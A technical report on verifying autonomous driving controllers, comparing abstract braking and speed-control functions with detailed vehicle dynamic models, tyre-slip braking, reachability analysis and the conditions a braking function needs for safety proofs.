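# Abstracting vehicle dynamics into braking and speed-control functions for verifying autonomous driving controllers

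## What is verified, and two ways to describe the car

An autonomous driving controller, or autopilot, is the software that reads the traffic situation around a car and commands its speed and steering. Verifying one means proving mathematically that the car will not collide in any situation the proof covers, including situations no one has ever driven through. The proof concerns the road and other traffic, the controller's decisions, and the vehicle dynamics, which are the way the car's motion responds over time to brake, drive and steering commands. The dynamics matter because a car can still collide after a correct decision to brake if it slows down less than expected.

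One can describe the car's dynamics with equations for tyres, brakes and drivetrain. Since 2020 Joseph Sifakis and Marius Bozga, computer scientists at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, and their colleagues have used a much shorter description, consisting of a few functions that give the distance the car needs to stop and the change of speed it can achieve in the next moment.

### The control loop

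Autoware, an open-source driving platform used in research and on real vehicles, has a typical design. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes it as a pipeline of four stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into a model of the surroundings, including nearby objects and the car's own position. Planning uses this model to compute a trajectory, a sequence of waypoints that each specify a position, a heading and a speed. Control converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration, which the vehicle, real or simulated, carries out. The car's new position, heading and speed go back to perception, and the cycle repeats. Control and the vehicle also form a smaller loop within this cycle, in which control uses the vehicle's reported state to correct its commands, by default in steps of 0.03 seconds. This report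 uses "controller" for planning and control together, since most of the proofs are about choosing a safe speed as well as reaching it.

Most of the proofs also assume that perception is correct. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, assume that a separate module provides an annotated map with the road geometry, the signals, and the positions and speeds of the obstacles. The module's view can be limited, so their controller must allow for an imaginary vehicle where the view of the road ahead ends, and for an imaginary car approaching at the speed limit where the view into a side road ends. The proof does not cover a pedestrian who is in plain view but whom the cameras miss.

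One exception is *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), which verified neural networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, so it did not have to assume that a separate perception stage was correct. The networks had to be small because the method needs more computation as they grow, and they only steered a simulated car moving at a constant 20 miles per hour.

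### Testing some cases and proving all of them

*Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of a safety property in formal verification as "for all times, an undesired outcome never happens". The two safety properties that matter most for the work on braking functions are that the car never collides and that it never exceeds the local speed limit. A parked car satisfies both, so progress is a separate property that needs its own proof. For example, *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) states extra conditions under which at least one vehicle is always moving.

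The usual way to look for violations is to run the system and observe it. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues write that simulation-based testing remains the main approach to validating driving systems, and their own tests exposed major defects in four open autopilots. Regulators rely on testing too. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to run audited safety processes, conduct credible testing and supply structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

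Testing can prove that a defect exists but cannot rule one out, because each passed test covers only one case and there are too many cases to test. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where it would take about 6.6 billion test kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an automated car does better. In their own experiment, they paired simulated images from the same spot on the road, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or under a low sun, and treated every blend of the two as a possible input. Their method uses the steering network's trained weights to calculate bounds on its output for this whole range of images. On one of the two roads, the calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes, whereas trying every combination of ten disturbance strengths across those positions would take 10¹³³ runs.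 Checking only the original images would have cleared a network whose worst steering error occurred at an intermediate strength.

A tester picks inputs and reports what happened, whereas a prover describes a set of inputs mathematically and derives a statement about every member of it, even if the set is infinite. But the prover's statement is about a mathematical model, which someone has to supply.

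### Stopping distance

The simplest useful model of a car is one that brakes at a constant rate. Let the car travel at speed v and lose b metres per second of speed in every second. It comes to rest after v/b seconds. Because the speed falls evenly from v to zero, its average on the way is v/2, and the distance is the average speed times the duration:

B(v) = (v/2) · (v/b) = v²/(2b).

Bozga and Sifakis use b = 3.4 m/s² in their examples, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the formula gives a braking distance of 113 m. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter.

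One can also find a stopping distance without the formula, by braking a car from 100 km/h and measuring. Brake approval under UN Regulation No 13-H (available on EUR-Lex) relies on such a test. A passenger car must stop from 100 km/h within 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres, with v in km/h, which comes to 70 m. The second term, 60 m, is the formula v²/(2b) with b = 6.43 m/s², the minimum average deceleration that the regulation prescribes. The first term adds 10 m, which makes sense because the measurement starts when the driver begins to press the pedal, before the brakes reach full force. The test requires cold brakes and a level road with good grip, so the result may not hold on a wet hill.

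### Invariants and contracts

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a country road when the back of a stationary queue comes into view 150 m ahead. Once a second, the controller chooses whether to speed up at 2.5 m/s², hold the car's speed, or brake at 3.4 m/s². It always takes the fastest option that still leaves room to stop before the queue.

With 150 m available, the controller cannot speed up, because the car would cover 29 m and then need another 135 m to stop. Holding speed uses 28 m and leaves 122 m, more than the 113 m the car needs to stop, so the controller holds. One second later, holding again would leave only 94 m, so the controller brakes. The car covers 26 m while slowing to 88 km/h. It now needs 87 m to stop and has 96 m.

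The free distance F is the length of road ahead that the car may use without conflict. At every decision in the example, B(v) ≤ F holds. A condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant, and by induction it is always true. To prove that a condition is an invariant, one checks that the starting state satisfies it and that any state satisfying it, whatever the speed and distance, leads to another that does. In the example, the second check succeeds because the controller can always brake. One second of braking used 26 m of road but also shortened the stopping distance by 26 m, so the margin did not shrink. These two checks cover journeys of any length without the need to list them.

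The desired property is that the car has not yet hit the queue, but this is too weak to be the invariant. A car 5 m from the queue at 100 km/h satisfies it, but no controller can keep it true for another second. The main skill in such proofs is finding a stronger condition that implies the desired property and that the controller can maintain.

The example also assumes that the queue does not roll backwards, which the controller cannot ensure. An assume-guarantee contract makes such dependence explicit by stating that a component delivers a certain behaviour provided its surroundings meet certain assumptions. In the 2022 paper by Bozga and Sifakis, each vehicle has a contract for one control cycle. The contract assumes that B(v) is no greater than the vehicle's free distance at the start of the cycle. It guarantees that the distance the vehicle then travels, plus the stopping distance from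 its new speed, is no greater than that same free distance. A central coordinator, which has its own contract, allocates the free stretches of road. If the current stretches do not overlap and every vehicle has stayed within its own, the coordinator allocates new stretches that do not overlap and that include all the free road each vehicle had left. Each contract's guarantee supplies what the other assumes, and together they yield an invariant for all the traffic. In the 2024 paper, traffic rules replace the coordinator in determining which stretch of road belongs to which vehicle.

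The example also includes a contract inside the car. When the controller calls for the brakes at speed v, it relies on the car to stop within B(v).

### What the proof is about

Without that assumption, the theorem does not rule out a collision. Suppose the controller uses b = 6.43 m/s², the figure from brake approval, and starts to brake from 100 km/h with exactly 60 m free. If the road surface allows only 3.4 m/s², the car reaches the obstacle at about 69 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a car with better grip.

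Platzer (2018), in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, explains that verification covers infinitely many behaviours, which no finite amount of testing could do, but that these are behaviours of the model. The real system inherits the guarantee only to the extent that it fits the model. Mitsch and Platzer concede in *ModelPlex* that any model deviates from the real world somewhere, and that the guarantee does not hold where the system does not fit the model.

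Adding detail to the model, such as the forces at each tyre and the build-up of pressure in the brakes, would make it more faithful but also make proofs harder. Ishii first modelled Autoware's vehicle with four equations for position, heading and speed. That model is still crude by engineering standards, yet its sines and cosines made its properties difficult to prove with the chosen proof software. Ishii completed a proof for a simpler model instead. In their survey *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) compare formal methods with simulated tests and road tests. They say that formal methods can cover the entire space of scenarios in a suitably abstract model, but rank them last for the realism of their models because the methods scale badly.

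Bozga and Sifakis (2024) take the opposite approach. They write that a controller issues commands based on knowledge of the dynamics of the car "as an electromechanical system". To avoid modelling that system in detail, they assume that two functions are known for each vehicle. The braking function B(v) no longer has to be v²/(2b) and can be any function that meets a few formal conditions. The speed-control function C(v, VL) takes the current speed v and the list VL of speed limits ahead, and returns the greatest speed change achievable in the next control period and the distance travelled in that time. They call the pair "a kind of contract" between the autopilot and the system that works the brakes and the steering.

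Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020) use similar braking and accelerating functions in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, and write that these free them "from the obligation to model vehicle dynamics". A proof that relies only on the functions applies to any car that satisfies them, whether a small hatchback or a loaded van. The car's engineers can decide how it achieves the braking, smoothly or with a jolt.

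A real car's stopping distance still depends on its tyres and brakes, but B(v) depends on speed alone, so somebody must fix the load, the slope and the grip of the road beforehand, or choose a B long enough for the worst combination the car will meet. If the chosen B is too short, the proof assumes that the car can stop sooner than it really can. If it is far too long, the car is safe but slow, and leaves gaps that other drivers will fill. The functions also leave out steering. The 2024 controller computes only a change of speed and a distance, and Bozga and Sifakis assume that the steering angle follows from the curvature of the road. A full dynamic model can in principle predict how stopping distance varies with load and grip, and what happens when the car brakes in a bend, though someone has to measure its parameters too. The question is therefore what the guarantee for a real car gains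 and loses when a couple of functions replace a system of equations as the description of that car.

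## The car as a full dynamic system, and what can be proved about it

A dynamic model describes a car's state as a list of quantities, such as position, speed and heading. Its differential equations give the rate at which each quantity changes under the current commands. The number of quantities needed depends on the manoeuvre. *CommonRoad* (Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger), a collection of benchmark problems for motion planning, provides four models of increasing detail, and *Vehicle Models* (Alrifaee, 2026), a university lecture, covers the same four.

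### From a point to a car that steers

The simplest model treats the car as a point mass. Its acceleration along the road, ax, and across it, ay, can take any values within a combined limit:

ax² + ay² ≤ amax².

Engineers call this limit the friction circle. Braking and cornering use the same grip, so if amax is 8 m/s² and the car needs 5 m/s² to hold its line in a bend, at most √(64 − 25) ≈ 6.2 m/s² remains for braking. The formula v²/(2b) is the straight-line case of this model.

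A point mass has no minimum turning circle, so it is useless for planning a parking manoeuvre. The kinematic single-track model, or bicycle model, merges each pair of wheels into one and lets the car move only where its wheels point. With wheelbase L, steering angle δ and heading ψ, and with a prime for the rate of change over time, the equations are

x′ = v cos ψ,  y′ = v sin ψ,  ψ′ = (v/L) tan δ,  v′ = a.

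The steering angle is a fifth state variable, because the wheels take time to turn.

Real tyres do not roll exactly where they point. A tyre that pushes the car sideways travels at a small angle to its own direction, the slip angle, and the single-track model adds this effect. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, use a version with six state variables: two for position, the heading, the forward speed v, the sideways speed w and the turning rate ψ′. If the front axle lies lf ahead of the centre of mass and the rear axle lr behind it, the slip angles are

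αf = δ − (w + lf ψ′)/v,  αr = −(w − lr ψ′)/v.

In the standard form of the model, each axle's sideways force is proportional to its slip angle. For a car of mass M and rotational inertia I,

M(w′ + vψ′) = Cf αf + Cr αr,  I ψ″ = lf Cf αf − lr Cr αr.

Fan and colleagues set the front stiffness Cf to 170,000 newtons per radian, so one degree of slip produces about 3,000 N. In reality the force levels off as the angle grows, but this model leaves that out.

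The multi-body model has 29 state variables and covers the suspension and the load, spin and slip of each wheel. Althoff and colleagues compared the models by simulating a BMW 320i in a left-hand bend at 15 m/s. The kinematic model took the tightest line, the single-track model ran a little wider, and the multi-body model ran widest. A planner that relies on the kinematic model therefore overestimates how sharply the car will turn.

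For braking, all four models assume that lower-level controllers can deliver any acceleration the planner commands within given limits. Althoff and colleagues note that many such controllers already exist for adaptive cruise control, and that one cannot abstract away the sideways dynamics to the same extent. So even in this tradition most of the detail concerns steering, and the treatment of braking is already close to the contract that Bozga and Sifakis make explicit. One has to model the wheel and the brake to examine whether the car can deliver the commanded deceleration.

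### Wheel and brake

A brake slows a wheel, and the road then pushes back on the tyre and slows the car. Kekatos (2015), in *Symbolic models for braking systems*, a master's thesis from Delft, describes straight-line braking with a single wheel that carries its share m of the car's mass:

m v′ = −Fx,  J ω′ = R Fx − T.

Here Fx is the force of the road on the tyre, T the brake torque, ω the wheel's rotation rate, R its radius and J its rotational inertia. The force depends on the slip ratio

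λ = (v − ωR)/v,

which is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. If the wheel presses on the road with load N, the force is Fx = μ(λ)N, where μ is the friction coefficient. Kekatos uses the Burckhardt formula, an empirical curve with three constants for each road surface:

μ(λ) = c₁(1 − e^(−c₂λ)) − c₃λ.

The curve rises steeply, peaks and then falls. The constants in the thesis give these values:

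| Surface | Slip ratio at the peak | Friction at the peak | Friction with the wheel locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Cobblestones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Snow | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Multiplying by 9.8 m/s² turns friction into deceleration. On wet asphalt that is 7.9 m/s² at the peak and 5.0 m/s² with locked wheels.

Differentiating the slip ratio and inserting the equations for v′ and ω′ gives

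λ′ = (1/v) · [(R/J) T − ((1 − λ)/m + R²/J) μ(λ)N].

The brake torque raises the slip, and the tyre force lowers it. Below the peak, the two settle into balance because more slip brings more force. Beyond the peak, the force falls as slip grows, so under a constant torque the wheel keeps slowing until it locks. With the values in the thesis (225 kg on the wheel, R = 0.28 m, J = 1 kg·m²), this happens on wet asphalt at any steady torque above about 520 newton-metres. Because of the factor 1/v, the same excess torque changes the slip ten times as fast at 3 m/s as at 30 m/s, which makes slip hard to control just before the car stops.

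An anti-lock braking system keeps the slip near the value where friction peaks. This shortens the stop on these surfaces and preserves steering, since a locked tyre offers no controlled sideways force. According to Kekatos, industrial systems rely on rules of thumb about wheel deceleration. A wheel that suddenly slows has probably passed the peak, so the system reduces the brake torque, lets the wheel recover and brakes harder again, and the slip cycles around its best value. The alternative is to control the slip directly, moving it towards a target. Kekatos argues that any slip between 0.1 and 0.2 is close to optimal on every surface. According to the constants, cobblestones are an exception, since a slip of 0.15 gives a friction of 0.75 there, compared with a peak of 1.00.

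The brake torque also lags behind its command. It is proportional to the pressure on the brake pads, and in a traditional hydraulic system the software can control only how fast that pressure rises or falls. Electromechanical brakes, which press the pads with electric motors, let it set the pressure directly. A simple equation for the delay is

T′ = (Tc − T)/τ,

where Tc is the commanded torque and τ a time constant. After a time τ, the torque has covered 63 per cent of the way to a new command, and after 3τ it has covered 95 per cent. Kekatos assumes electromechanical brakes with a negligible delay.

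The load N changes too, because braking presses the front of the car down and lifts the rear. At deceleration d, a car with wheelbase L and its centre of mass at height h transfers a load of M·d·h/L from the rear axle to the front. Fan and colleagues' car has a mass of 1,500 kg and a wheelbase of 2.6 m. If its centre of mass is assumed to be 0.55 m high, braking at 7 m/s² transfers about 2,200 N, a third of the rear axle's load at rest. This lowers the torque at which the rear wheels lock. Althoff and colleagues include load transfer in their single-track model, but Kekatos's single-wheel model cannot represent it.

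Electric cars can also brake by running the motor as a generator, which slows the driven wheels and charges the battery, while the friction brakes supply the rest of the brake torque. The motor's possible contribution varies. A motor that can absorb 100 kW provides at most 3,600 N at 100 km/h, enough to slow a 1,500 kg car at 2.4 m/s². A full or cold battery accepts less power, and the motor's contribution fades as the car comes to rest. Software has to blend the two torques so that their sum follows the command, even though the motor responds faster than hydraulic brakes. A complete model of such a car therefore needs two torques with separate lags, and the battery's limits. Kekatos leaves the joint design of regenerative and anti-lock braking to future work.

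### How well the parameters are known

The wheelbase is easy to measure. The mass depends on the load, and Kekatos lets it vary between 200 and 250 kg per wheel. Friction is much less certain. For wet asphalt alone, the thesis considers c₁ from 0.66 to 1.06, c₂ from 24 to 44 and c₃ from 0.3 to 0.7. Across these ranges, the peak friction varies from 0.54 to 1.02.

Even the current state can be hard to determine. Calculating slip requires the car's speed over the ground. Optical sensors can measure this speed but are too expensive and fragile for production cars, which estimate it from other signals. The estimate is least reliable at low speed, where slip changes fastest.

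Engineers obtain other constants by fitting the model to driving data. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) did this for a one-tenth-scale racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. They used a kinematic model with four state variables, in which the speed follows the throttle with a lag of the same form as the brake equation. The fitted time constant was 0.51 s for the simulated car and 0.34 s for the physical car. Each fitted model matched its own data well, so a close fit in simulation did not mean the constants would carry over to the physical car.

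### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes a set that contains every possible path, whereas a simulation produces one path from one state, with one value for each constant. Zhao and colleagues single out reachability analysis among formal methods because it is naturally suited to making safety statements about dynamical systems.

The user first chooses bounds for the starting state, the commands, and disturbances such as wind or uncertain grip. The software computes a set that contains every state the car could be in after a short time step, and another that covers all the moments during the step, so that it does not miss a brief collision. It repeats this from the end of each step until a chosen time, the horizon. It also computes reachable sets for other vehicles. If the car's sets never overlap with an obstacle or another vehicle's set, no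 collision is possible in the model before the horizon.

For most nonlinear models, no one can compute the reachable set exactly, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the true one and may be larger. The simplest shape is a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each quantity.

Consider a car that brakes in a straight line from position 0. Its speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, and its deceleration is between 6 and 8 m/s² and may vary from moment to moment. After 0.1 s, the lowest possible speed results from the slowest start and the hardest braking, and the highest from the fastest start and the lightest braking:

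v lies between 19.5 − 0.8 = 18.7 m/s and 20.5 − 0.6 = 19.9 m/s.

The same two cases bound the position:

x lies between 19.5 · 0.1 − ½ · 8 · 0.1² = 1.91 m and 20.5 · 0.1 − ½ · 6 · 0.1² = 2.02 m.

After one step, the width of the speed range has grown from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s and the width of the position range from zero to 11 cm. After one second, the speed is between 11.5 and 14.5 m/s and the position is between 15.5 and 17.5 m.

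This growth is real, because a car that brakes at 6 m/s² does end up further along than one that brakes at 8 m/s². The computation adds more growth. In this example the extreme cases are easy to see, but a general tool may have to multiply the time step by the lowest and highest speeds that occur during it. These are 18.7 and 20.5 m/s, so the tool would place the car between 1.87 and 2.05 m, a range of 18 cm. Using two steps of 0.05 s narrows the range to 14.5 cm but doubles the computation.

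The shape of the set causes further growth when the car steers. A region 2 m long and 0.2 m wide at 45 degrees to the axes needs a box of 1.56 by 1.56 m, which has six times the area. The next step then starts from the whole box, including the positions the car cannot reach.

If the braking example continues until the car stops, the stopping distance is between 23.8 and 35.0 m. The upper bound is 20.5²/(2 · 6), which is the braking formula with the highest speed and the weakest deceleration. On a straight road, the set computation therefore gives the same worst-case stopping distance as a braking function. The set computation is more useful where the worst case is harder to identify, especially in steering.

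### What the computation costs

Musau and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small model can run fast enough for use on the road. Their program repeatedly computed boxes covering where the scale car could be over the next second if it kept its current command, and switched to a cautious fallback controller if any box touched an obstacle. It had 25 milliseconds for each check and refined the boxes by halving the time step while time remained. The average check took 9 to 15 milliseconds, depending on the computer and the speed. In the worst configuration, the program missed just under 3 per cent of its deadlines.

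They also measured how uncertain parameters affect the sets. A 10 per cent uncertainty in the fitted constants multiplied the total area of the boxes by 2.6, and 30 per cent multiplied it by more than eight. Larger boxes touch more obstacles, so the main controller's share of driving time fell from 80 per cent with exact constants to 45 per cent at 30 per cent uncertainty. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the area was 3.5 times as large even with exact constants.

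Verification takes longer for full-size cars in realistic traffic. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025) compared verification tools on a traffic scenario in which a kinematic single-track car follows a planned path. The planned path adds five state variables, so the complete system has ten. Three tools proved that the car avoids collisions, in 150, 168 and 357 seconds. The tool that took 168 seconds proved a weaker result, because it treated the disturbances as unknown constants rather than as varying over time. The scenario also assumes that the car measures its position to within 2 millimetres, while Musau and colleagues give 10 centimetres as the accuracy that full-size cars need. Larger errors would enlarge the sets and could make the proof fail.

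Fan and colleagues tried to cut the time by training a neural network to imitate a classical tool. With the six-variable single-track model, the tool needed 10.25 seconds for each time step, so a check over five steps took almost a minute. The network, trained on a million of the tool's results, needed 0.099 seconds per step. It gave the same result as the tool, safe or unsafe, in all 200 random situations, 100 with one car and 100 with two.

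The network is faster than the tool, but nothing guarantees that its position set contains every position the car could reach. In the single-car tests, its set covered 98.6 per cent of the tool's set after one step and 95.1 per cent after five. The missing positions may not be reachable, since the tool's own set is an over-approximation, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a guarantee could occasionally lead to a wrong verdict. The 200 matching verdicts are test results and do not rule out errors in untested cases. The network also works only for the mass, tyre stiffness and other constants in its training data, so a heavily loaded car would need a new network.

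Other recent work keeps the guaranteed enclosure and tries to compute it faster. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses interval arithmetic, as in the braking example, to compute full reachable sets for every candidate plan during operation.

### Synthesising a brake controller

Kekatos applied formal methods to the brake itself. The aim was for an algorithm to derive an anti-lock controller that was correct by construction, given the slip equations and the requirement that the slip reach a narrow band around a target value and stay there.

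Such an algorithm needs a finite number of states, so Kekatos simplified the equations in stages. The first stage replaced the friction curve for wet asphalt with three straight lines, which lay below the curve so that the model would not overstate the braking. The second divided the range of speeds and slips into 169 regions and made the equations linear in each. The third used a fine grid to turn the continuous range into 600,000 states. For each state and each of two torques, zero or maximum, Kekatos then used reachability analysis to determine all the states the wheel might be in one millisecond later. This took about 16.5 hours.

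The algorithm then assumes that every choice of torque will have its worst possible outcome. It finds the states in the target band from which some choice of torque always keeps the slip in the band, then works backwards to all the states from which some choice is certain to lead there. This produces a look-up table of the permitted torques for each speed and slip. In simulated braking from 15 to 10 m/s, the controller met the requirement, though the slip oscillated around its target.

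The guarantee covers only one road surface and speeds from 5 to 35 m/s, and it holds only at the sampling instants. It assumes that the slip is known exactly, that the torque matches its command instantly and that no load shifts between the axles. The controller also has to act every millisecond, at the fast end of the 1 to 20 milliseconds that Kekatos gives as typical for brake systems. Adding the brake lag would make the torque a third state variable. With 100 torque levels, the grid would have 60 million states, and the computation would take more than two months at the same pace.

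Kekatos also designed seven controllers by conventional methods and simulated them with the original friction curve. All seven distances were between 76.7 and 77.0 m, which seems to include a second of driving before the brakes engaged. In this test, with known friction, the choice of anti-lock method hardly affected how far the car travelled, which gives some support to replacing the whole brake system with one distance. However, these results come from simulations, not proofs. Kekatos tried to prove that one of the designs settles by searching for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks along every path of the system, but found none.

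### The guarantee and its horizon

A successful reachability analysis proves that for every starting state, command and disturbance within the stated bounds, the car in this model hits nothing up to the horizon T. If the computed set overlaps with an obstacle, the analysis is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie in a part of the set that the car cannot reach. Showing that a real car stays within the model's sets, a property called conformance, requires separate evidence.

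The horizon matters because a car can be clear of an obstacle at time T but already unable to avoid it. Braking at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 2.9 seconds, so a one-second check cannot rule this out. Musau and colleagues chose one second because their scale car could stop within that time from its top speed of 1.5 m/s. But they had not verified the fallback controller, and collisions still occurred with the safety check in place, including in four of five runs in the hardest setting for their camera-based neural network. In later experiments, they eliminated collisions by lengthening the horizon considerably, and the fallback controller then drove much more of the time.

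Requiring the car to always have a safe fallback can extend a finite check to unlimited time. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions, computes a fail-safe manoeuvre alongside each plan, which must lead to a state that remains safe indefinitely. The stationary-queue example used the same reasoning, since the controller could always fall back on braking. Theorem provers, which work with formulas instead of numerical sets, can also cover unlimited time, usually with simpler models.

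### What the extra detail is worth

Steering requires this detail because a braking function cannot show whether a car that swerves around an obstacle will stay in its lane, and even the kinematic model overestimates how tight a bend the car can take. A model of the wheel and brake can also reveal faults that a model of the whole car's motion cannot, such as a controller that is too slow to prevent a wheel from locking.

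The detailed model guarantees a shorter stopping distance than v²/(2b) only if the car can tell how much grip it has. On wet asphalt with the standard constants, the slip model gives a maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s², and the car stops from 100 km/h in 49 m. If the peak friction may be as low as 0.54, as in the range that Kekatos considers, a guarantee has to be based on 5.3 m/s², and the distance rises to 73 m. The simple formula v²/(2b) gives the same distance with b = 5.3 m/s².

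## The braking function and the conditions it must satisfy

A braking function gives the distance in which a car can stop from each speed, replacing the tyres, brakes and load transfer of a dynamic model. A developer can define it by a formula or estimate it from experiments. The function must meet certain conditions before it can be used in a safety proof, and even an exact stopping-distance curve can fail to meet them.

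### Definition

Wang and colleagues define B(V, v), for speeds 0 ≤ v ≤ V, as the distance the car travels while braking from V to v. They shorten B(V, 0), the distance to a full stop, to B(V). For a constant deceleration b,

B(V, v) = (V² − v²)/(2b).

Other formulas are allowed, provided that they have three properties. Braking from a speed to itself takes no distance, so B(V, V) = 0. Braking in two stages takes the same total distance as braking in one, which is called additivity:

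B(V, v) + B(v, w) = B(V, w).

Finally, braking to a lower speed takes more distance, so B(V, v₁) > B(V, v₂) whenever v₁ < v₂. The paper has this inequality reversed, contradicting its own formula, (V² − v²)/(2b), which decreases as the target speed v rises. The error doesn't affect the proofs, because they need only the fact that the stopping distance B(v) increases with v.

Setting w = 0 in the additivity equation gives B(V, v) = B(V) − B(v), so the function of one speed determines the function of two speeds. With b = 8 m/s², a car needs 56.25 m to stop from 30 m/s and 25 m from 20 m/s, so it needs 31.25 m to slow from 30 to 20 m/s.

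Bozga and Sifakis therefore use only B(v) in their 2024 paper, and require that B(0) = 0 and that B(v₁) > B(v₂) whenever v₁ > v₂. They also rely on additivity, though they do not list it. To check that a car can slow from v to a speed limit V that begins d metres ahead, they test whether B(v) ≤ d + B(V). This test is correct only if slowing from v to V takes a distance of B(v) − B(V).

Additivity holds for one fixed way of braking. A car that slows from 30 to 20 m/s at 4 m/s² and then brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² needs 62.5 + 25 = 87.5 m, whereas braking at 8 m/s² throughout takes 56.25 m. In 2022, Bozga and Sifakis defined B as the minimum distance the vehicle needs to stop in an emergency. The minimum is taken over how hard the controller can brake. If the road, load or state of the brakes can vary, B has to be the longest of the resulting distances.

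### The upper bound and the one-step condition

Safety requires B to be an upper bound, meaning that from speed v the real car can always stop within B(v).

The proof also needs a condition on each step of the braking. The vehicle contract of 2022 limits the distance travelled in a period plus B of the new speed to the free distance F, and the car has to be able to fulfil it even when B(v) = F and there is no margin. Suppose the car brakes for one period, travels Δd and ends at speed v′. In the tightest case, it fulfils the contract only if

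Δd + B(v′) ≤ B(v).

Bozga and Sifakis prove that v²/(2b) meets this condition when the car brakes at b. In a period Δt the car covers vΔt − bΔt²/2 and its speed falls to v − bΔt, so

Δd + B(v′) = vΔt − bΔt²/2 + (v − bΔt)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) = B(v).

The two sides are equal whatever the length of the period, as long as the car is still moving at the end of it.

If the one-step condition holds for every step of a stop, B is an upper bound on the stopping distance. Adding the inequalities cancels the intermediate values of B, so the total distance is at most B(v) − B(0) = B(v). The converse is false, and a car with slow brakes will later serve as a counterexample.

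For very short steps, the condition becomes a minimum deceleration. In a moment dt, a car with deceleration a uses v·dt of road, while its stopping distance falls by B′(v)·a·dt, where B′ is the slope of B. The condition holds if

a ≥ v/B′(v).

For v²/(2b), the right-hand side is b. Other functions give a minimum deceleration that changes with speed, which suits brakes that are weaker at high speed. A car that brakes harder than the minimum also satisfies the condition and gains some margin. B can therefore be a pessimistic description of the car rather than an exact one, as long as the car meets the minimum at every moment.

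### A brake with a delay

Suppose a car keeps its speed for half a second after the brake command and then slows at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

B(v) = 0.5v + v²/16.

From 30 m/s, this gives 15 + 56.25 = 71.25 m. The figure is exact, so B is an upper bound. B is also zero at rest and strictly increasing, so it has both properties that Bozga and Sifakis listed in 2024.

Suppose this car starts to brake at 30 m/s with exactly 71.25 m free. It travels 15 m during the delay and another 9.0 m while slowing to 27.5 m/s, which leaves 47.3 m. But B(27.5) is 13.75 + 47.3 = 61.0 m. The one-step condition fails by 13.75 m, the distance the car covers in half a second at 27.5 m/s, because the formula includes a delay that is already over.

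If the car keeps braking, it stops just short of the obstacle, but the invariant B(v) ≤ F no longer holds, so the proof fails. The 2024 controller could not issue a command, because its speed-control function is undefined in such a state. If the car instead released the brakes for an instant and had to wait out the delay again, it would need the full 61.0 m to stop and would reach the obstacle at about 53 km/h. Its speed and free distance are the same in both cases, so no function of speed alone can distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one.

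Additivity fails for the same reason. Braking from 30 to 27.5 m/s and then starting a new braking manoeuvre to a stop takes 24.0 + 61.0 = 85.0 m, compared with 71.25 m for a single manoeuvre. The corresponding property of an autopilot is determinacy: a manoeuvre restarted from one of its intermediate states continues as before. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the eight autopilots tested lack determinacy, a related consistency property, or both.

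Ignoring the delay is worse because it makes B too short. In simulations in *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances* (2023), a safety rule designed for vehicles without delay failed to keep vehicles safe when their commands took effect late.

### Letting B depend on the brakes

The repair is to make B depend on the current state of the brakes as well as on the speed. Let r be the part of the delay that is still to come. It is 0.5 s while the brakes are off and 0 once they grip. Then

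B(v, r) = r·v + v²/16.

While the delay runs for a time t, the car travels v·t and the remaining delay r falls by t, so the distance travelled plus the new value of B stays the same. Once the brakes grip, the calculation for constant deceleration applies. The one-step condition now holds throughout. At 27.5 m/s with the brakes on, B is 47.3 m, exactly the distance left. Releasing the brakes resets r to 0.5 s, which increases B, so the controller may release them only if the distance left is at least the new B.

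Real brakes build up force gradually. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, describe a system from the company Mobileye that brakes early and smoothly on behalf of a human driver. Its stopping distance depends on the speed v and the current deceleration, here called a. The deceleration grows by j every second until it reaches b, which takes T = (b − a)/j seconds, and then stays constant. If the car is still moving at that point, its total stopping distance is

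B(v, a) = vT − aT²/2 − jT³/6 + (v − aT − jT²/2)²/(2b).

With b = 8 m/s² and j = 16 m/s³, a car travelling at 30 m/s with its brakes off needs 63.7 m to stop if it brakes as hard as these limits allow. After half a second, it has covered 14.7 m, slowed to 28 m/s and reached the full deceleration of 8 m/s². The formula now gives 49.0 m, which equals the remaining stopping distance. Calculating the distance at the same speed as if the brakes were off would give 55.9 m.

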